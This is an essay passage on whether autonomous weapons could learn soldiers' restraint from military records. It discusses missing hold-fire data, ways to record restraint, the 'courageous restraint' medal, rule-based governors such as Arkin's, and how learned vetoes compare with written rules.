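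Some statisticians argued that the missing encounters need not be such an obstacle. Researchers can measure discrimination after a stop, they said, if the people stopped are comparable across races once the files' other details are taken into account. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that this condition would hold only if different biases cancelled out exactly. For instance, if officers stopped only minorities for jaywalking, they would have to be as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault.

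### Estimating missing decisions from differences between officers

Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, found a way to estimate who is missing from arrest records. They used 134,361 arrests in Chicago and Seattle and records of about 2.2 million shifts worked by almost 5,000 officers. The shift records matter because they include days when an officer made no arrests.

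Their method depends on two assumptions. Officers who work the same area at the same time of day and week must come across the same potential arrests, and at least one officer must be willing to arrest anyone that any other officer would arrest. If both are true, that officer's arrests show what the whole group of potential arrestees looks like, and other officers make fewer arrests because they let some of these people go.

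One officer makes too few arrests for a precise estimate, so Goncalves and colleagues looked at arrests by the officers in the top 1 per cent for arrests per shift, adjusted for where and when they worked. Black people made up 56 per cent of all arrestees but about 49 per cent of those arrested by these officers. Less active officers were more selective and disproportionately arrested Black people.

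Police officers used force in 2.3 per cent of arrests of people who were not Black, and the rate was 0.55 percentage points higher for Black people. Correcting for missing arrests doubled the estimated gap to 1.1 points. Other ways of identifying the most active officers gave gaps between about 0.8 and 1.6 points. The paper's figures also imply that officers made only about 11 per cent of the arrests that the most active officers would have made in their place. Goncalves and colleagues thus estimated the number and racial make-up of a large group of unrecorded decisions.

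They also tested their assumptions. If the assumptions hold, an officer who arrests almost as many people as the most active officer can't have a very different mix of arrestees. They found no clear violations of these limits, which is encouraging but does not prove the assumptions.

The same reasoning could recover hold-fire decisions from a file that contains only firings. Suppose two crews guard one checkpoint on alternate nights, and a roster shows who was on duty. Over several months, the first crew fires at 40 cars and the second at 10. If both met the same traffic, and the first crew would have fired at any car that the second did, the second crew must have held fire about 30 times:

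| | Cars with children visible | Other cars |
|---|---|---|
| First crew fired at | 12 | 28 |
| Second crew fired at | 1 | 9 |
| Second crew's estimated hold-fire decisions | 11 of 12 | 19 of 28 |

The second crew's estimated firing rate is 8 per cent for cars with children and 32 per cent for the others. A learner could not have worked out these rates from the file of firings alone. The argument's third premise remains true of that file, but the roster supplies much of the missing information, even though it doesn't record restraint.

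Armies would find these conditions hard to meet. Drone crews who take turns watching the same area come closest, since a duty roster may assign them almost at random. Infantry units differ in their weapons, orders and terrain. The people they face also adapt. Drivers may avoid a checkpoint where soldiers shoot readily, and fighters may attack the unit that hesitates, so two units on the same road may meet different traffic.

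The second assumption may fail too, because a crew that is quick to fire at cars might be slow to fire at men digging beside the road. The method also shows nothing about people whom even the most aggressive crew would spare, so it would miss restraint that every soldier shares, which probably includes much of what an army would most want a machine to learn. The crew that fires most may also be breaking the law. Data on its shootings would then make the other crews' lawful behaviour easier to measure, but an army that noticed such a crew would have to stop it, even if that made the measurement harder.

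### What an army could record

Recording the decisions themselves would be more reliable. Bailey, Best and colleagues (2003) asked for something similar in *Review of shootings by police in England and Wales*. They examined 24 shootings and called it "critical" that firearms units collect better information on incidents where no shots were fired, for comparison. The shootings had also been hard to analyse because police forces reported them differently, so they recommended a standard form.

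Aborted attacks are the easiest hold-fire decisions for an army to start recording, because several people usually know about them and some of the paperwork already exists. A headquarters could record the intended target, the expected harm to civilians, and when and why the attack was cancelled. The form would need to separate concern for civilians from bad weather, a failed weapon, doubt about the target and a superior's refusal. Wheeler argues that police should record every level of force in their ordinary incident reports, since a database of only shootings lacks the cases needed for comparison. For a patrol, that would mean one form covering warnings, raised weapons and shots, though it would miss cases where a soldier recognised a farmer at once and never raised his rifle.

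Sampling drone video could capture some of those less noticeable decisions. After each flight, a computer would pick a few minutes of video at random, including uneventful ones, and the crew would say whether they had noticed anyone they could have attacked and why they hadn't. They would have to be allowed to answer "We didn't see him" or "I don't remember." Because the army would set the sampling rate, it would know how many decisions each label represents, which it can't know when soldiers decide what to write down.

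Suppose a force films 600,000 minutes in a month, containing 600 hold-fire decisions. A random 1 per cent sample would cover 6,000 minutes but include only about six of the decisions. Using software to select the footage in which an armed person was within reach of an armed drone would be more efficient. If that footage came to 20,000 minutes and contained 570 of the decisions, labelling one minute in five would find about 114. If each minute of footage took two minutes to label, the crews would need about 133 hours.

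The remaining 580,000 minutes need checking in case the software overlooks certain people. Labelling one minute in 200 would add 2,900 minutes and would probably find no missed decisions, but it could find none even if there were as many as 600. A force that relied on such a small check could miss half of its crews' decisions to hold fire without knowing it, and those decisions might involve a particular kind of person, such as people standing in doorways.

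Aviation offers a third model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other mistakes from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and removed the names before analysing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A military version could invite soldiers to describe the times they almost fired at someone and what made them stop.

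Such reports would be voluntary, so they would not show how often soldiers hold fire. They would be more useful for finding cues that nobody had thought to put on a form, such as the way a frightened crowd moves. A designer could then look for those cues in the sampled video to find out how much they mattered.

### The costs of keeping the record

Soldiers might fear that these records would be used against them. A soldier who lets a suspicious man go has broken no rule if the law and his orders allowed it. But if the man kills someone the next day, investigators and grieving families will know whom to blame when they read the entry "could have fired, chose not to". The records could also matter after an unlawful attack. If a crew's own labels show that it regularly noticed children on video of a certain quality, the crew will find it harder to claim that it could not have seen the children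 it killed.

An army could promise not to discipline soldiers for what they report about holding fire, as the aviation regulator does for honest mistakes. It could not extend the promise to war crimes, which commanders have a duty to act on. It would also have to keep the records secret from the enemy, who could use them to learn what makes crews hold back. If enemy fighters discovered that crews never fire near a particular kind of building, they would have a reason to move into one. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check what a machine had learned.

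The work of reporting depends on how often soldiers or police have occasion to hold fire. The officers in the FBI survey each recalled doing so about once every four and a half years, so detailed reports would add little work for them. Soldiers at a busy checkpoint might raise their weapons many times a day. They could report only on randomly chosen days, which would also keep the sampling rate known. Phoenix reduced the work for its police by having them record pointed guns in the ordinary incident report, with body-camera video for supervisors to review (UPI, 2019).

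Recording decisions can also change them. Shjarback and colleagues (2021), in *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document*, studied what happened after the Dallas rule took effect in January 2013. According to their newspaper article, which the blog Grits for Breakfast (2021) reposted, Dallas police shot at people an average of 15.3 times a year in the previous decade and 13.0 times a year from 2013 to 2018. The share of cases in which officers had mistaken something like a phone for a gun fell from 18 to 4 per cent. Injuries to officers did not rise.

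The researchers suggest that officers may have drawn their guns less often or taken more time to identify a threat. They compared one city before and after the change, and shootings began to fall only in late 2015, so something else may have contributed. The political science website Good Authority reports that only about 46 per cent of American police agencies required a report for every drawn gun in 2013, and that those agencies had significantly lower rates of fatal shootings, though they may also have been more careful in other ways.

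Such an effect would be a good reason, from the public's point of view, to adopt the rule even if no machine ever learned from the reports. It complicates a designer's work, though, because soldiers who know they will have to explain a raised weapon may behave differently from those who don't. If they behave better, a machine could reasonably learn from the improved behavior. But they might instead raise their weapons just as often and report it less. Dallas could check its reports against its shootings, which are hard to conceal, but nobody has an independent count of how often officers pointed their guns.

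### A medal for not firing

NATO's force in Afghanistan considered going further and rewarding restraint. In 2009 its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, told troops to limit force that might kill civilians, even at some risk to themselves. This policy became known as "courageous restraint" (Felter and Shapiro, *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, 2017). In May 2010, the British general Nick Carter, who commanded NATO troops in southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for it. A NATO spokesman, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *"Courageous Restraint" Medal* (2010), compared holding fire at personal risk to the acts that earn awards for valour.

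Felter and Shapiro give an example of the behaviour the policy's supporters had in mind. In January 2010, an angry crowd in Helmand province surrounded a unit of US Marines after a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. People threw rocks and bricks, and several Marines suffered concussions. The rules of engagement would have justified more force, but the Marines did not use it, and the crowd dispersed when it learned that the Taliban had invented the story. In the following months the unit was unusually good at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were. Felter is not a neutral witness, because he led the NATO team that promoted recognition of such restraint, but this is a clearer record of discretionary restraint than most databases contain.

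The proposal met strong objections. Troops and experts worried that a medal would embolden the enemy and confuse their own side, according to a news report reposted on a soldiers' forum (Richard, 2010, *Medals for "courageous restraint"*). A Washington Times editorial (2010) complained that the medal implied American troops had a natural urge to slaughter civilians. Many soldiers also disliked the wider policy. "Courageous restraint is a lot easier to say than to implement," a British sergeant in Helmand told a reporter. Felter and Shapiro describe a Ranger platoon that was taking fire from a thick-walled building, with one man seriously wounded. The platoon asked for a helicopter missile strike, but headquarters refused and told it to withdraw. Snopes (2010) reported in July that commanders had shelved the medal without awarding any.

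The refused missile shows why a record of restraint needs to include who made the decision. The platoon wanted to fire, but headquarters refused. Another Ranger commander said his men complied partly because they feared an incident would shut down their task force. A log could record both cases as compliance with the policy, but neither shows that the soldiers themselves judged the harm too great.

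Civilian casualties fell even without the medal. After the policy changed, NATO's forces killed or injured about 0.02 civilians per combat incident, half the earlier rate. The medal would have produced written accounts, because a commander who nominates someone has to describe the threat, the risk and the decision. A designer might have learned a good deal from these accounts about which considerations matter, but they would have been a poor guide to ordinary practice, since commanders would tend to nominate people for dramatic cases that ended well.

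A reward would also give soldiers a reason to create opportunities for restraint. A patrol that wanted recognition could aim at drivers it had no intention of shooting, then report that it had spared them. The log would record more restraint, but drivers would be in more danger, because a soldier who aims at someone may fire by accident or provoke a real fight. Ukraine's points for captured soldiers are harder to earn dishonestly because a unit has to produce a prisoner, whereas it is hard to tell whether a soldier decided to spare a driver or never intended to shoot.

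Random sampling is less vulnerable, because crews don't know in advance which minutes a computer will choose. An army could reduce the temptation further by keeping the labels from anyone who decides on medals or promotions. Crews might still give a nobler reason for holding fire than the real one, particularly if they knew their answers would train a weapon. Random sampling would not detect that.

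## What written rules supply that examples do not

An army can forbid an act without any examples of people committing it or refraining from it. The ban on attacking people who have clearly surrendered applied in full from the first surrender after it took effect. Constraint inference needs evidence, and it could conclude nothing about school courtyards from a file of thirty strikes on mortar teams in open fields. A commander could have banned strikes on courtyards in one sentence. This difference is the best support for the argument's conclusion that learning cannot replace written rules. The conclusion also depends on how much of soldiers' restraint anyone can put into a rule.

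### "Never" and "hardly ever"

In *LAWS and the Law*, an article on lethal autonomous weapon systems, Kevin Schieman (2022) imagines a machine trained on lawful actions in war but given no explicit representation of the law. It would pick up patterns, much as a chatbot picks up language. The law forbids soldiers to target civilians intentionally under any circumstances. Schieman argues that the machine would learn at best a similar ban that holds other things being equal, and he sees "a vast moral difference" between the two.

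No finite record of soldiers' decisions can show that the rate of shooting civilians is zero. Suppose a record contains 3,000 opportunities to shoot a civilian, and nobody fired. If soldiers actually fired once in every 1,000 such opportunities, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of a record this clean. A model such as logistic regression also never predicts a probability of exactly zero.

A designer can avoid this by allowing the learner to consider only absolute bans, as Scobee and Sastry did, but then the absoluteness comes from the designer, not the soldiers' behaviour. The data may also leave the scope of the ban unclear. Crews that never strike in courtyards may be obeying "never strike in a courtyard" or "never strike in a courtyard unless a senior commander is there". If no senior commander was ever present in one, the two rules fit the record equally well, but a commander who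 means the first can write it down.

Schieman also distinguishes following a rule from happening to comply with it. He borrows the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, on which a person follows a rule only if accepting it explains what the person does. Someone who types with shoes on complies with a possible rule requiring shoes at the keyboard, but isn't following one. A machine might likewise spare civilians in every test because the civilians in its training films all appeared in daylight, and nobody would know until it operated at night. Schieman concludes that people can never be confident a trained model has learned the proper rule, since they cannot easily see how it reaches its outputs.

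### Whether compliance is enough

A civilian facing the weapon has little reason to care whether it follows a rule or merely complies with one, as long as it doesn't shoot. Schieman has some sympathy with this reply, and writes that if machines could comply without any reference to the law, all sides might be considerably better off than with human soldiers. Hua (2020) makes the case at length in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*. Deep learning can draw distinctions that a programmer could not specify, and engineers may one day be able to give a weapon the goal of minimising civilian harm. Hua would judge such a weapon by how predictably it complied with the law, and would require the best achievable compliance.

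The reply looks even stronger when a machine applies the written rule, because "never fire at a civilian" becomes "never fire at anyone the software classifies as a civilian". Suppose the software mistakes 2 per cent of civilians for fighters. Among 1,000 civilians, the rule leaves 20 unprotected. A learned model follows the rule only approximately, but if it fired at one civilian in 200, it would shoot five of the 1,000 and save more people than the categorical rule.

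However, the two machines fail for different reasons. The 20 are mistakes of fact, so better recognition would reduce their number. The five may include civilians whom the learned model recognised but shot anyway, because something else in the scene resembled cases in which soldiers had fired. Better recognition would not save those civilians. Hua's proposal also relies on a designer to state the goal of minimising civilian harm, because soldiers' records do not contain it.

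Schieman's technical objection holds up less well today than his logical one. He wrote that trained models can handle cases that fall between known ones but struggle with cases outside that range, though he allowed that larger models might change this. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, and many now accept rules in plain language. But an instruction is just another input to a learned model, which may not follow it. Jang and colleagues' robots, for example, all moved when they had no task, even though they had been instructed not to.

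Most of Schieman's article concerns how hard rules are to follow, which counts against relying on rules alone. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". In its 1956 field manual, the US Army interprets this as a ban on assassination, which a machine could not work out from the wording alone. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in naval and air operations, but what this demands depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable". Rules can also serve conflicting aims. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles so that the wounded can get care. Yet rules of engagement in counter-insurgencies have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used them to recover weapons and intelligence. An army can forbid an act without giving an example, but it often needs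 examples to explain what the ban covers.

### If judgment cannot be written down

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that the trouble with rules goes deeper. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post, sets out their argument as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
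2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

They add that whoever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgment, which makes the argument an objection to autonomous weapons.

The first premise assumes that a robot can only carry out instructions its designers have spelled out. Purves and his co-authors cite Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use in decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning does not need such a list. The programmer writes instructions for finding patterns in sample cases, and the machine derives its own principles from them. A machine that emulated a human brain would not need a moral code either. This reply weakens the premise but does not show that a machine would learn good judgment. If the sample cases omit most decisions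 to hold fire, the machine may derive bad principles.

For the second premise, Purves and his co-authors rely on philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. McDowell held that however carefully someone drafts a moral code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Dancy thinks moral judgment responds to the particulars of each case and does not consist of general principles. The blog post describes this as somewhat plausible but too uncertain to persuade everyone to reject the weapons.

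The conclusion might not matter much even if it were true. In the post's example, a soldier with sound judgment is slow and often misperceives things, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors partly concede this objection and fall back on a second argument, that anyone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons. They imagine a sociopath who obeys every law of war but doesn't care about the suffering he causes, and suggest that sending a machine to fight is as objectionable as sending him. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, answers that most people welcome driverless cars, which will also make life-and-death decisions without moral reasons.

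A list of prohibitions can be useful without capturing all of moral judgment. A ban on attacking people who have surrendered protects them even if no code could tell a soldier everything about when to shoot. But if moral judgment cannot be fully written down as rules, that is a bigger problem for a machine that has only rules than for one that learns, because learning might be the only way to capture what the rules leave out of soldiers' judgment.

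### The restraint that no rule requires

The laws of war state what restraint is required and leave any further restraint to the soldier. Heller points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the laws do not oblige anyone to spare a combatant who is a lawful target. A machine that attacked whenever the law allowed would have shot the man holding up his trousers.

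An army can turn some discretionary restraint into rules. After Scharre's team met the girl with the radio, a commander could have ordered troops not to fire at young children even if they were scouting. That one case would have been enough to write the order, without a data set. Orwell's decision not to shoot a man holding up his trousers is harder to turn into a rule. A rule protecting men who were holding up their trousers would almost never apply, and one protecting any enemy who seemed a "fellow-creature" would still leave the machine to determine who that was.

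An army might not want a general rule of mercy. Heller retells a story from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view and decided to scare him off instead of killing him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller adds that if enough soldiers spared lawful targets, their side would lose, which would be bad if it was resisting aggression. Enemies could also plan around a written exemption because, unlike a soldier's pity, it would be predictable.

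### Arkin's governor, and guilt after the fact

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts that machines would make mistakes. In his view they need only do better than soldiers, who often break the law, and they would have the advantage of feeling no fear or anger. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, built and demonstrated a prototype of a component that applies explicit rules. It works in four steps:

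1. The robot's other software proposes a lethal response to a situation.
2. The governor checks the proposal against a set of constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. If the proposal is permissible, it goes ahead. If not, the governor replaces it with the "null response", and the robot does not fire.
4. After a veto, the governor notifies the planning software so that it can make a new plan, and tells the operator which constraints the attack might have broken.

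Arkin told Robohub that much of this work uses first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every x, if x is a hospital, do not fire at x". Heller notes that Arkin's proposal would require permission from two people to override the constraints that persist across missions. According to Hyman, a technology writer, Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use the system.

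Saving the governor's notifications would produce a log of decisions not to fire, with the reason for each. The log would record the restraint that the rules required of the machine, so it could help engineers find badly drafted rules, but it would not show whom a soldier would have spared.

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a second component, which uses simulated guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. According to a New York Times account relayed in Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, the program compares the destruction expected from a weapon with the destruction that occurred. If the difference is large enough, the robot's guilt level crosses a threshold and it stops using the weapon.

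This kind of guilt rises only when an attack does more harm than the robot expected. A missile that wrecks five houses would raise the guilt level if it was expected to wreck two, but not if it was expected to wreck five. The adaptor also learns only from attacks that took place, a selection that affects military records too. If the robot underestimates the harm, it corrects the estimate only after someone has suffered. If it overestimates the harm and the governor blocks the attack, the estimate stays wrong because there is no result to compare it with.

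Everything the adaptor learns leads it to use less force. Arkin and Ulam suggest that their method could extend to compassion and empathy. Those emotions would be closer to what moved Orwell, but the prototype used only guilt.

### Learned estimates and written tests

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) gives learning a larger role. It proposes a system whose first half, which may use neural networks, lists the available attacks and predicts the likely results of each. Human annotators score sample results for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and a model learns to score new results the same way.

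The second half consists of explicit tests. They remove any attack that breaks a treaty, falls short of the commander's goals or fails one of several legal requirements. An attack is proportionate if

IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the expected military advantage, and p is the highest acceptable ratio between them. A further test chooses the attack with the lowest ratio, which is not always the one that harms the fewest people. A harm of 4 for an advantage of 100 beats a harm of 1 for an advantage of 20. The system then ranks the surviving attacks by military advantage.

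Kwik and colleagues separate the legal reasoning from the neural networks so that people can inspect the reasoning even if the networks remain opaque. The tests can still give wrong results if their inputs are wrong. Suppose p, the maximum allowed ratio of harm to advantage, is 0.5, the advantage is 10 and the model predicts a harm of 4. The ratio is 0.4, so the attack passes. If a better estimate of the harm would have been 8, the ratio would have been 0.8 and the attack should have failed, even though the test applied the rule correctly. Someone also has to choose p, and the officers whom Statman and colleagues surveyed could not agree on anything comparable.

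Gaps in the record of hold-fire decisions would have little effect on this system, since the annotators score results rather than copy soldiers' choices. For the same reason, it would not learn whom soldiers spare. Its formulas also do not easily represent a decision not to attack. Holding fire brings neither harm nor advantage, so the ratio of the two is zero divided by zero. The system would hold fire only when every available attack had failed a test. Kwik and colleagues present their design as a legal minimum to which armies can add ethical limits of their own. They have not built it, and they acknowledge that some parts, such as telling civilians from fighters, may be very difficult.

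### Soldiers as teachers

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps fear under control. He discusses a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation thinks a human soldier would understand the scene and a machine might not. Heller agrees that if the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing helpful, a person would be better able to recognise play. He then changes the example so that the boys are fifteen, there is fighting all around, and the soldier is a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

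Such mistakes are common. Heller cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification.

Both versions of the scene may occur, but the one that ends in a shooting is more likely to be recorded. A machine trained on these records would therefore learn more from the exhausted recruit than from the soldiers who saw that the boys were playing. A designer could remove unlawful and mistaken shootings from the training data, but would need a written standard to identify them. Even a machine that learned entirely from examples would thus depend on rules for choosing those examples.

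Heller goes too far in dismissing mercy towards combatants. He writes that the mere possibility of mercy counts for little because nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to. His source is a Vietnam War figure for the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy, not for how often they shot when they could. If 90 soldiers in 100 fired at some point, they could still have held fire most of the times they had someone in their sights.

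Heller's objection applies more to copying what soldiers do under fire than to asking them afterwards, when they have slept. He prefers that people check a weapon carefully before its mission rather than try to control it during combat, because they have time to think beforehand, as do people who write rules.

### Three machines and a man beside children

The imitation section's example of an armed man standing beside children can be used to compare three arrangements. Soldiers could have shot such a man in 610 cases and fired in 10. Suppose that law and orders forbade firing in 390 cases, because the expected harm to the children was excessive, and permitted it in the other 220, which included all 10 firings. The soldiers then showed required restraint 390 times and discretionary restraint 210 times.

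The first machine has only a learned model, which cannot distinguish the forbidden cases from the permitted ones and fires at random, at the rate it learned. The second has only rules, and it recognises all 390 forbidden cases and attacks in all the others. The third applies the same rules, after which the learned model can cancel an attack but never start one. The table shows roughly how often each would fire, depending on how many hold-fire decisions the army logged.

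| | No hold-fire decisions logged | Uneven log | Complete log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 390 forbidden, 220 permitted | 300 forbidden, 169 permitted | 6 forbidden, 4 permitted |
| Rules alone | 0 forbidden, 220 permitted | 0 forbidden, 220 permitted | 0 forbidden, 220 permitted |
| Rules plus learned veto | 0 forbidden, 220 permitted | 0 forbidden, 169 permitted | 0 forbidden, 4 permitted |

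Let r be 1 where the rules permit firing and 0 where they forbid it, and let q be the firing rate the model learned. The first machine fires at rate q, the second, which has only the rules, at rate r, and the third at rate r × q. When hold-fire decisions are missing from the log, q moves towards 1. The first machine then comes closer to firing every time, but the third never fires more often than the second. The gaps weaken the third machine's extra check but cannot make it fire where the rules forbid it.

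The vetoes that remain are fairly trustworthy. If a log keeps every firing, it can only be missing decisions not to fire, so its gaps can only exaggerate how often soldiers fired. The third machine will miss many vetoes that better data would have produced, but the gaps won't cause it to veto attacks that soldiers would usually have made.

The model's check on attacks may still be weakest where soldiers were most careful. If trained on the uneven log, it would veto 53 per cent of permitted attacks on lone men but only 23 per cent of permitted attacks on men beside children. A commander who knew only that part of the machine was trained on soldiers' restraint might expect the opposite.

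A veto can also catch some failures of the rules. If the software failed to recognise 39 of the 390 forbidden cases, a machine with rules alone would fire in all 39. A veto trained on the uneven log would reduce this to 30, and a veto trained on a complete log would reduce it to less than one. These figures assume the rules and the veto fail independently. If both rely on a camera that doesn't show the children, both may fail to stop the shot.

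The learned component can do harm even if it can only withhold fire. If someone is about to shoot at a patrol, a veto could get soldiers killed, and American commanders are obliged to defend their units. A designer could exempt self-defence from the veto, but the machine would then have to recognise hostile intent, which is hard even for soldiers.
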